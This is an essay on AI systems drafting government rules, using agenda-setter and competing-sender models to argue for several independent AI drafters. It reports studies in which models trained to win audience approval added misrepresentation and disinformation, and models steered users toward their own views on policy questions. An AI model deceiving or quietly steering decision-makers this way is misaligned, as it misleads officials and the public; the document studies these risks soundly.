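# Keeping AI systems different so that people can choose between competing drafts

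## Who writes the options that people choose between?

Many decisions in government and business start from a text that the decision-maker did not write. A minister receives a draft bill, a manager receives a contract, and the head of an agency receives a proposed rule. AI systems now write some of these texts. When one system writes the only draft, the organisation that built it and the people who configured it gain considerable influence over the outcome, even though a human still signs. One possible remedy is to keep several independently developed AI systems in use, so that their drafts compete for the decision-maker's approval. The reasoning comes from political economy, where scholars have long studied the power of whoever writes the proposal. Whether it applies to AI depends largely on how much the drafts of separately built systems differ.

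The US Department of Transportation is the best-documented case so far. In January 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported from internal records and interviews with six staff members that the department planned to write federal regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's AI model. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees the month before, a presenter typed keywords from a topic the audience had suggested into Gemini, which produced something resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency proposes a rule. One staff member recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. The presenter reportedly said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, and one employee came away thinking that staff would become proofreaders. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20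 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He said he did not need very good rules and added, "We want good enough." A staff member with knowledge of the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

It is hard to establish how far other US agencies have gone, because they do not disclose which rules they wrote with AI. Those that use or test AI in rulemaking do so mostly to manage public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. But *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) gives the example of a tool, reported by the Treasury, that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. The administrative-law scholar Bridget Dooling concludes that the public no longer knows who is writing the rules,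 according to her abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its government said that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones, and it created a cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to oversee the work, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). A white paper followed in January 2026, written by the cabinet's secretariat with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a G42 group company (UAE Government, 2026). Its principles include human oversight and putting coherence and clarity ahead of speed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In September 2026 the country launched an AI adviser to its cabinet, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026).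 The cabinet's secretary-general said in November that the legislative system itself was still under development, in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

AI drafting may still be a good idea. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* defends it, and some of the researchers who spoke to ProPublica thought that, with supervision and openness, it could save rule writers significant time. The narrower problem discussed here is having only one source of drafts, which would matter even if every draft were competent.

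### What a lone drafter can take

This section uses four terms. The *chooser* is the person or body that picks, accepts or rejects drafts but does not write them. The *drafter* is the AI system that writes an option, together with the organisation behind it. The *fallback* is what happens if the chooser rejects every draft, usually that the present situation continues. The *drafter's rent* is what the drafter gains by steering the outcome toward its own preference, which it can do because the chooser's only alternative is worse.

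Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed the model behind these terms in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, a study of local referendums on public spending. A school board or bureau proposes a budget, and the voters can only approve or reject it. Nobody else may put a budget on the ballot, so voters cannot hold out for the one they would like best. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the proposer wants the largest budget it can get and knows what the voters want. It therefore asks for the most that a majority will accept over the fallback.

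A single chooser and a line of numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Let positions on the line stand for the strictness of a rail-safety rule. The chooser's ideal is 5, and a rule is worse for the chooser the further it lies from 5 in either direction. The fallback is the existing rule, at 2. That is 3 steps from the ideal, so the chooser will accept any draft no more than 3 steps away, which means anything from 2 to 8. The only drafter has an ideal of 10. It proposes 8, the acceptable point nearest to 10, and the chooser accepts. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, the example assumes that a chooser who is indifferent says yes.)

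The chooser started 3 steps from its ideal and is still 3 steps away, now on the other side. The drafter got the whole benefit of the change, going from 8 steps away from its own ideal to 2. A faithful drafter would have proposed 5, and the drafter's rent, measured from that point, is 3.

In general, if the chooser's ideal is *c*, the fallback is *q*, the drafter's ideal is *d*, and they lie on the line in the order *q*, *c*, *d*, the lone drafter proposes whichever is smaller, *d* or 2*c* − *q*. Moving the fallback while leaving the two ideals at 5 and 10 gives these results:

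| Fallback | Drafts the chooser would accept | Outcome with a lone drafter | Chooser's distance from 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 5, then 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3, then 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1, then 1 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 (no change) | 2, then 2 |

The first three rows illustrate Romer and Rosenthal's main result, that the proposer can extract more when the fallback is worse, because voters lose more by rejecting the proposal. This led them to the odd-looking conclusion that most voters can be better off if a board may levy some tax without asking them, since a "no" vote then no longer means zero spending. They also pointed to a natural test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget was based on its 1916 spending, raised by 6 percent a year. Other things equal, districts that had spent little in 1916 should end up with larger budgets decades later.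 They were still working on that test in 1978.

The last row of the table shows that the drafter also has the power to withhold an option. With a fallback of 7, the chooser would accept a move to 5, but the drafter prefers 7 to anything the chooser would accept, so it does best by proposing no change. The chooser gains from the lone drafter only when the fallback is worse for the chooser than 0, and then only because the drafter has no reason to go past 10.

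Much of the worry about AI in rulemaking is that officials won't read drafts carefully. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a "maximalist" use of AI in which a language model decides what to regulate, justifies the rule and rebuts the public's comments, while officials rubber-stamp the result. Requiring officials to read more closely would help with that, but it wouldn't help the chooser at 5, who reads the draft perfectly, compares it correctly with the fallback and still gains nothing.

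### How well the model fits AI

An AI system does not need to want anything for the model to apply. Its "ideal" is the outcome its drafts lean toward, whether because of the vendor's commercial interests, the instructions of whoever configured it or a slant in its training text. But a system that leans toward 10 without knowing what the chooser will accept might propose 10 and be refused, or propose 6 and leave the chooser better off. The figure of 8 therefore applies to a drafter that knows the chooser's limit and uses it. A vendor that tunes its system on which drafts customers accept could conceivably bring it close to that limit without anyone intending to.

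Choosers can usually also edit drafts, unlike voters in a referendum. Suppose the chooser's ideal is 5, and writing a draft there is as burdensome as accepting one that is 1 step away. The chooser will then refuse anything beyond 6, and the rent falls from 3 to 1. If writing is as burdensome as accepting a draft 3 or more steps away, the right to edit makes no difference. The chooser is protected by the ability to write an alternative with reasonable effort, and that ability can be lost. ProPublica found that the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. An agency that keeps the formal right to rewrite a draft but loses the people who could do it moves closer to the lone-drafter case.

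The line also assumes that the chooser at 5 knows that 5 is possible. A real official reading a 200-page rule may not notice that an exemption, or a whole group of affected people, is missing. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked language models how proposed US regulations should change and compared the answers with comments that people had actually filed. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched a human comment. Most of the models agreed most often with government commenters (with up to 68 percent of their claims) and least often with labour unions (as little as 26 percent). This evidence is indirect, because the models were commenting on rules rather than drafting them, but it suggests the kind of thing a lone AI drafter might leave out. A chooser who sees only one draft has little to check it against.

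The broader fear is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, economies and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human work and judgment. As AI replaces that work, people could lose influence bit by bit, without a sudden takeover or any AI system scheming for power. In their account, elections and parliaments continue and politicians still formally decide, but they increasingly turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. The thesis is disputed; *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for instance, criticizes scenarios of this type. The lone-drafter problem does not depend on the thesis, however, because it can arise in one department with one contract.

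### The proposal to keep several drafters

At the end of their paper, Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition among several proposers would move the result toward what the median voter wants or whether some of the monopoly power would survive. They also noted that a single proposer always produces a decision and limits the resources spent on deciding, which open competition may not do.

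The proposal to keep several AI drafters bets on competition. With a rival draft on the table, the chooser no longer has to weigh 8 against 2 alone. For that to help, somebody has to keep the rivals both available and different, and there are three main instruments for doing so:

- **Varied training.** Developers build models from different data, with different methods or for different purposes, so that the drafts differ at their source.
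- **Public or sovereign models.** A *public model* is one that a public body funds or governs, or that serves a public purpose. A *sovereign model* is one that a state has built or controls so as not to depend on foreign suppliers. Either can supply a draft from an organisation whose interests differ from those of the commercial vendors.
- **Multi-vendor procurement.** Public buyers spread their contracts over several suppliers. Where the market would leave only one, they pay to keep a *second source*, an additional supplier that the buyer deliberately keeps in business, often at extra cost.

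Ordinary purchasing tends to work against keeping AI systems different. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari examined AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that some run for a decade or more. They also warn about cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and other governments adopt it without holding their own competition. This saves time but can put many jurisdictions on the same terms.

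### Many products, many vendors, independent drafts

An institution can use many AI products and still have only one drafter. A ministry might license a legal research assistant, a drafting tool and a program that summarises public comments, under three brand names, and later discover that all three run on the same underlying model. Buying from separate companies does not guarantee different drafters either, because of how developers make these models.

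Developers first train a *base model* on an enormous quantity of text. It can continue a passage but does not yet behave as an assistant. *Post-training* turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example answers to imitate, and in reinforcement learning, they reward answers that score well. A company can skip much of this work by starting from an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, or by using *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Two firms with different owners and separate contracts may therefore sell models derived from the same one, and even firms that start from scratch may train on much the same text.

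The chooser needs *independence* between drafters, the degree to which one drafter's errors, omissions and biases do not predict another's. Suppose each of two drafters overlooks a serious objection in one draft out of five. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it in only one case out of 25. If they always overlook the same things, both will miss it in one case out of five, and the second draft will reassure the chooser without making the objection any more likely to be caught. Researchers have found *correlated errors* among today's models, meaning mistakes or omissions that several models share more often than chance would produce. Measuring this overlap takes some care, since two good drafters will often agree because both are right.

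## How does a second drafter change what the chooser gets?

Suppose the chooser in the rail-safety example, whose ideal is 5 and whose fallback is 2, asks a second AI drafter for a rule. The first drafter's ideal is still 10, and it would still like to end up at 8. The second drafter's ideal is 0. Both drafters know what the chooser wants and care only about which rule takes effect. The chooser picks the draft closer to 5.

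A draft at 8 now loses, because the second drafter can offer 2.5, which is slightly closer to the chooser's ideal of 5. The first drafter would much rather have 7 than 2.5, so it offers 7. The second answers with 3.5, the first with 6, and so on. Whenever the winning draft isn't at 5, the drafter on the other side can offer one slightly closer that it also prefers, so the undercutting stops only when both offer 5. The first drafter's rent falls from 3 to 0. The fallback also stops mattering. With a fallback of 7, a lone drafter could block any change by proposing none, but now the drafter at 0 would propose a draft the chooser prefers to 7.

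Now give the second drafter an ideal of 9 instead of 0. It could offer 7 and win, but it likes 8 better than 7, so it has no reason to. The outcome stays at 8. (If both drafters happened to offer 5, neither could pull the outcome back up alone, so that would be stable as well. But nothing pushes them there, and both would rather be at 8.)

If the same two drafters care only about winning, as a vendor might if it were paid for each accepted draft, they instead both end up at 5, even though both think that is too lenient. A draft at 8 loses to one at 7.9, which loses to one at 7.8, and so on down to 5.

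| Drafters' ideals | What they care about | Outcome, with a fallback of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 alone | The rule | 8 |
| 10 and 9 | The rule | 8 |
| 10 and 6 | The rule | 6 |
| 10 and 4 | The rule | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | The rule | 5 |
| 10 and 9 | Winning | 5 |

If drafters care about the outcome, the chooser needs a second drafter on the other side of its own ideal from the first, and a mild opponent at 4 does as well as an extreme one at 0. If there is no such drafter, one on the same side as the first helps if its ideal is closer to the chooser's than the outcome the first drafter could get alone. Ten more drafters with ideals beyond 8 would add nothing. If drafters care only about winning, two are enough and their views don't matter. Real vendors presumably fall in between. They want the contract, but they can't drop a slant that comes from training data in order to win it, especially if they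 don't know it is there.

Two drafters are enough only because the chooser can see what position each draft takes. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rivals compete to be chosen by a receiver by disclosing information about the quality of their proposals. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

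### What a like-minded second drafter can add

The line leaves out what the drafters know. A second drafter with the same bias as the first may still know something the first doesn't. The model closest to competing drafts, from Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb's *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, accounts for this. In it, a principal has to pick one of two experts' proposals and cannot amend either. Each expert has a bias and a separate, noisy reading of the right action.

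When both experts are biased upward, competition leads each to propose more than it would alone, instead of pulling them toward the centre. The principal always takes the lower proposal, so an expert whose proposal is chosen can infer that its rival's reading was higher and that its own was probably too low. Each expert allows for this in advance, much as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the fact that winning suggests having overestimated the prize. The principal still does better with two equally biased experts than with one, because the choice between proposals draws on both readings. It also does better than with two experts whose biases are equal in size but opposite in direction, because with opposite biases it mostly takes the proposal of the expert biased downward, and much of the other's information goes unused.

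This complicates the lesson from the line, where drafters at 10 and 9 were no better than one. Two drafters with the same slant can help if their errors are independent, as Ambrus and colleagues assume, but not if they make the same errors. Ambrus and colleagues also find that a modest reward for being picked brings proposals closer to the truth, while a large one can overshoot and leave the principal worse off.

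### The convex hull condition

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study when competition protects a chooser whose options can differ in any number of ways. The chooser has to act without knowing everything relevant, like a doctor who has to treat a patient before being sure of the diagnosis. Several AI drafters have relevant information, and each has its own preferences about what the chooser does. Preferences are scores between 0 and 1 for every combination of an action *a* and a state of the world *y*. The chooser's score is *u*(*a*, *y*), and drafter *i*'s is *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*).

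The drafters move first. Each commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how its system will reply to anything the chooser might write. In practice, this means training a model, adding its safety filters and deploying it. The chooser learns how the different systems behave and then decides how to use them. In this setup, a draft is one kind of reply, a recommendation to take a particular action. The comparison is imperfect because this chooser can take any action and lacks only information, whereas the chooser on the line lacked a draft at 5.

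A lone adviser can leave such a chooser no better off, just as the lone drafter did. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) analyse an adviser that knows a string of ones and zeros and a receiver that tries to guess it. The receiver wants to guess as many digits correctly as possible, while the adviser wants the receiver to guess 1 as often as possible. If the digits are statistically independent and the adviser pursues its own aim as well as it can, the receiver guesses no better than without advice. Otherwise, the advice can raise the receiver's expected score by at most half.

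Collina and colleagues show that several biased advisers can do far better, provided that they satisfy the *convex hull condition*. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

−ε ≤ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the drafters' preferences must match the chooser's to within a small error ε, but no single drafter has to be close to the chooser. The possible averages form the convex hull of the drafters' preferences, which is a segment for two drafters and a filled triangle for three.

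If everyone's loss is the square of the distance on the line from their ideal, the average of the losses of drafters at 10 and 0 is the chooser's loss plus a constant 25, so the condition holds with ε = 0. For drafters at 10 and 4, it holds with weights of 1/6 and 5/6. For drafters at 10 and 9, no weights work, because every weighted average of their ideals lies between 9 and 10 and the chooser's ideal is 5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If losses are proportional to distance instead of its square, the condition fails for drafters at 10 and 0, but the undercutting still ends at 5.

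### Why the chooser loses at most 2ε

The strongest result concerns the best-AI selection game. The chooser tries out all the drafters, works out which one would serve it best on average, and then uses only that one, much as an agency might sign with one vendor after a trial. The drafters that lose still care about what the chooser does. In every *Nash equilibrium*, where no drafter could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs, the chooser gets an average score of at least *V* − 2ε. Here *V* is the average score it would get from a perfectly aligned drafter.

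The proof is short:

1. Suppose the chooser gets less than *V* − 2ε in some equilibrium.
2. Any drafter could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned drafter would use. The chooser would then pick that drafter, because *V* beats everything else on offer, and the outcome would be the same whichever drafter had switched.
3. In equilibrium no drafter gains by switching, so each scores at least as well under the present outcome as under the aligned one. Since no weight is negative, the same is true of the weighted average of their scores.
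4. That average matches the chooser's own score to within ε, apart from the constant, which cancels. It is therefore worth at least *V* − ε under the aligned outcome and at most the chooser's present score plus ε under the present one. The present score must then be at least *V* − 2ε, which contradicts the first step.

The argument turns on the fact that the chooser's gain from a better outcome is a weighted average of the drafters' gains. If the chooser has something substantial to gain, at least one drafter gains too, and that drafter will offer it. With squared distances on the line, a move from 8 to 5 has these effects:

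| | Loss at 8 | Loss at 5 | Gain from the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser at 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Drafter at 10 | 4 | 25 | −21 |
| Drafter at 0 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| Drafter at 9 | 1 | 16 | −15 |

The drafters at 10 and 0 gain an average of 9, the same as the chooser, and the drafter at 0 has a strong reason to act. The drafters at 10 and 9 both lose from the move, so neither will offer it.

In this game, the drafters the chooser doesn't use still protect it, because the possibility of choosing one of them constrains the winner. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a chooser who consults every drafter before acting, as long as a single aligned drafter could have led it to the best action. Their version for a chooser who makes mistakes, but picks better actions more often, adds further losses to the 2ε.

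### Two stories about drug makers

The paper's own example is a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each system favours better treatments, other things equal, but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and each system adds 0.3 to the score of its own:

| Drug prescribed | Benefit to the patient | Score for A's system | Score for B's system | Score for C's system | Average of the three |
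|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

On its own, Company A's system would steer the doctor to drug A, although drug B is better for the patient. But the systems' biases cancel, so their average score is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, and the condition holds exactly. If A's system were misleading the doctor, C's system would gain by honestly recommending drug B, which it scores at 0.6, over drug A, which it scores at 0.5.

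The biases cancel only if every relevant company takes part and every possible action is to prescribe one of their drugs. If some patients would do better with no drug, the companies share a bias toward prescribing, and competition removes only the biases on which they differ. The average then gives every prescription an advantage of 0.1 over no prescription. With the best choice of constant, ε is 0.05, and the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 0.1.

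*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two firms each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well. Each firm can either let consumers find out whether its drug would work well for them or keep quiet. If both keep quiet, each sells to 25 percent of consumers, and if both disclose, each sells to 34 percent. But if only one discloses, it sells to 20 percent and its silent rival sells to 40, because most consumers learn that the disclosed drug won't work well for them, and those who always buy choose the other one. Each firm does better by keeping quiet whatever its rival does, so consumers learn nothing, although the two firms would disclose if they colluded.

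The two stories differ in what each party can reveal. The doctor's AI systems all have the same information, so any of them can expose the truth about a rival's drug, but each of the two firms can reveal facts only about its own. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that full disclosure would be an equilibrium if the firms could also publish evidence about each other's drugs. Their general condition is that each sender must be able, alone, to bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative, whatever the others do. Competition is guaranteed never to reveal less than collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if this condition holds. For AI drafting, this favours giving both drafters the same files and letting each see and criticise the other's draft. A vendor with exclusive access to an agency's data could, like a drug firm, stay silent about facts that its rival has no way to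 reveal.

Even then the guarantee has limits. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that in a version of the model where senders can run any experiment they like, competition can still cause a coordination failure that leaves the receiver strictly worse off. They also assume that information costs nothing to produce, that senders move at the same time and that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. That last assumption looks doubtful when the senders are language models that can produce a thousand pages in minutes.

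Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied experts who aren't bound by what they say and whose claims the decision-maker can't check. They found that consulting two experts never helps if both are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Consulting two extremists, however, is useless. The published article, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth when the biases are opposed. On the line, drafters at 10 and 0 served the chooser perfectly, but that chooser could recognise a draft at 5 when it saw one.

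### Difference without rivalry

On the line, collecting and comparing drafts from systems with different slants doesn't help the chooser if each drafter writes as though it were alone. The drafter at 10 offers 8, the drafter at 0 proposes no change, and the chooser is still 3 steps from its ideal.

Collina and colleagues make the same point with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' scores add up to the judge's, so the convex hull condition holds once the weights are rescaled. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the prior odds anyway. The defence reports all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. Half is the most it can include and still win an acquittal, because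 the judge acquits when the odds are even. The judge averages 5/3, instead of the 2 they would get by always being correct.

Two AI systems trained by different companies without regard to each other are in much the same position as these lawyers. The theorem applies only if something makes each drafter respond to the other, such as a vendor that studies why it lost, or a procedure in which each system sees the competing draft and can improve on it.

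### Do real preferences meet the condition?

Collina and colleagues first tested whether averages of many imperfect systems come closer to a person's preferences than the best single system does. To stand in for the person, they asked a model to play an everyday person with common sense and score each action in 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They then had another model rephrase the instruction in 100 ways and treated each rephrasing as a separate AI. A second test used film ratings from MovieLens, with real viewers' average ratings as the target.

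The best weighted mix of the 100 AIs cut the mean squared error by about 52 percent on ETHICS compared with the best single AI. On MovieLens it cut the error by 71 to 75 percent, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. A plain average did poorly on both, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. The best mix used about 18 of the 100 AIs on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. The theorem holds even if nobody knows these weights, because they only describe where the chooser's preferences lie among the drafters'.

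The 100 "AIs" were all prompts to one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and so was the "human" in the ETHICS experiment. A blind spot in that model would affect both the target and every attempt to match it, so the test could not detect it. Results were similar when the researchers started from six different characters, such as a utilitarian or a legal analyst, but these were also prompts to the same model. Whether prompting can stand in for separately built systems is a separate question. MovieLens is better evidence because its target comes from people, though predicting average taste in films is very different from judging a regulation.

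A third test used OpinionQA, a dataset of answers that Americans and nine language models gave to survey questions on topics such as gender, race and climate. The best weighted mix of models, with no negative weights, consistently came closer to an individual's answers than the best single model, and the fit generally improved with more models in the mix.

All three tests measured average error, but the condition limits the largest error across all actions and states. A mix could match the chooser on nearly everything and still be badly wrong about the clause that matters most.

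Developers who all aim at the user's preferences may miss in different directions, so that their errors average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many such developers would be enough. For a choice with ten actions and ten states, 415 drafters with independent errors would bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. This is a cautious upper estimate that assumes equal weights, and well-chosen weights could reduce it. But no agency will buy from anywhere near 415 vendors. With only a handful of drafters, opposing interests like the drug makers' are more likely than averaged errors to satisfy the condition.

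The researchers also simulated the selection game in markets of up to five or six drafters. Most of these markets were invented, and one used ratings by fans of different film genres. Each drafter began with the advice it would give as a monopolist, and the drafters then took turns revising their advice to win the chooser away from whichever one it had picked. The chooser always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second drafter already brought a significant gain. That is encouraging for procurement, since a second vendor is far easier to arrange than a tenth, but the simulated drafters knew exactly what they wanted and how the chooser would react.

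### One model for many choosers

A provider usually serves many users, who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users and compares two kinds of market. In a personalized market, each provider can give different users different conversation rules. In an anonymous market, each provider must offer everyone the same rule, as happens with open-weight models or API access without user accounts.

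Personalization protects users when each provider's preferences split into separate parts for separate users, and each user's preferences are close to a non-negative mix of the parts that concern that user. Every user then does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information the providers share. If one user were badly served, some provider would gain by offering that user something better, without changing anything for the other users. Only a subset of providers has to meet the condition, so adding a badly slanted provider doesn't undo the guarantee. Adding a user with unusual preferences doesn't undo it either.

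Both protections can fail in the anonymous market. In the paper's counterexample, one provider wants the first user to be well informed, but wants even more for the second user to stay ignorant and do nothing. The other provider wants the reverse. Informing one user means informing both, so both providers keep quiet and neither user learns anything. A stricter condition, in which each provider's preferences are a mix of the users' preferences, rules this out under some further assumptions, but adding a single user can break that guarantee.

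On survey data, Collina and colleagues found that the stricter condition was harder to meet, with errors 30 to 40 percent larger. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest to approximate with any mix of models. Adding one or two models to the first greatly improved coverage of the worst-served group.

This suggests that governments would get some value from a model that a vendor configures for one department, and that a single public model serving everyone on identical terms may have a weakness. But personalization helps only where providers compete, because a lone provider that can tailor its advice to each user can also exploit each one separately.

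### What the theorem takes for granted

In equilibrium, each drafter has to use its best rule given everyone else's. Yachbes and Tardos cite work showing that finding even one drafter's best rule is computationally intractable in general when several senders compete, so real vendors will settle for something cruder. The guarantee also depends on some drafter noticing that it would gain by serving the chooser better, and acting on it.

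Assuming *commitment* is reasonable for a model that stays fixed after release, but less reasonable for systems that keep memories, act over long periods and adjust to each customer. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may need a different theory, in which drafters and choosers respond to each other continuously.

The theorem also assumes no collusion. In an equilibrium, no drafter can gain by acting alone, but two could still gain by acting together. If one vendor cares mostly about rail rules and the other mostly about aviation rules, both may prefer to leave each other's favourite drafts unchallenged.

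Finally, the chooser has to *evaluate correctly*. In the selection game, it knows how well each drafter would serve it on average across all its decisions. Likewise, the undercutting on the line worked because the chooser could tell that 7 was closer to 5 than 2.5 was. If officials prefer a draft because it is clearly written or sounds confident, drafters will compete on clarity and confidence, regardless of how the rule affects rail safety.

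## Does competition produce better drafts or only more persuasive ones?

Competition between drafters rewards whatever wins the chooser's approval, which may include false claims as well as polished prose. If an invented accident statistic makes a rail-safety draft more convincing, competition will reward the drafter for inventing it.

People may not judge AI advice well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI adviser in 30.5 percent of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. Some imbalance is expected when an adviser is usually right, but richer interfaces didn't help participants tell good advice from bad.

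People also don't always pick the adviser whose recommendation matches their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people choose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The most popular adviser, chosen 40 percent of the time, appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Participants may have wanted to hear the other side from someone who seemed to share their outlook. Still, a drafter could exploit the same preference by justifying an unwelcome rule with reasons the official likes.

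### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn only from an audience's choices. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people with different life stories, who said which version they preferred and why.

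El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learned to imitate the winning version and the reasoning that had led to it. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions. They then had each trained model compete with its untrained original on new items, while GPT-4o compared every message with its source and flagged problems. The results for text feedback include these:

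| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
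| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Across the five problems and two models, misalignment rose in nine of ten cases, with the exception shown in the last row of the table. The models were prompted to stay truthful, but a trained model described a protective case for a Garmin watch as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

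The increases look large as percentages (disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 percent) but smaller as shares of all messages. They also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou used age, income and education instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The models had 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than anything a ministry would use now. But real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), so the gains in persuasiveness were not just an artefact of simulation.

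Dishonesty could succeed in this experiment because the audience saw only the messages and could not check claims against the source. The competing messages also promoted the same product, so there was no incentive for one to expose false claims in the other. An agency can change both conditions. Given the source, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators on 88 of 100 sampled messages, so a routine audit of factual claims looks feasible. Suppose a false claim raises a vendor's chance of winning a contract by 6 percentage points, and an audit has a one in ten chance of catching it. Lying is then unprofitable if being caught costs the vendor more than 60% of the contract's value.

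Audits have two weaknesses here. El and Zou's models developed bad behaviors as a by-product of training, so penalizing a vendor works only if the vendor finds the cause and trains the behavior away. Auditors can also check a claim in a draft much more easily than they can notice a missing exemption.

### Advice that leans without saying so

A draft can also mislead without containing anything false. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. To find each model's own side, they first made it choose several times. Then, in fresh conversations, they told the model that the user was leaning one way or the other and asked for help thinking the question through.

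Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply supports the model's own side. Let *s*₁ be the score when the user leans toward that side and *s*₂ the score when the user leans against it. Then

own influence = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2  and  user's influence = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

A model that simply agrees with everyone scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that gives everyone its own view scores 4 both times, which reverses the two figures. Grok 4.6 did this on student debt, opening every reply with "No" whichever way the user leaned. On the 50 public-policy questions, the models differed widely:

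| Model | Own influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

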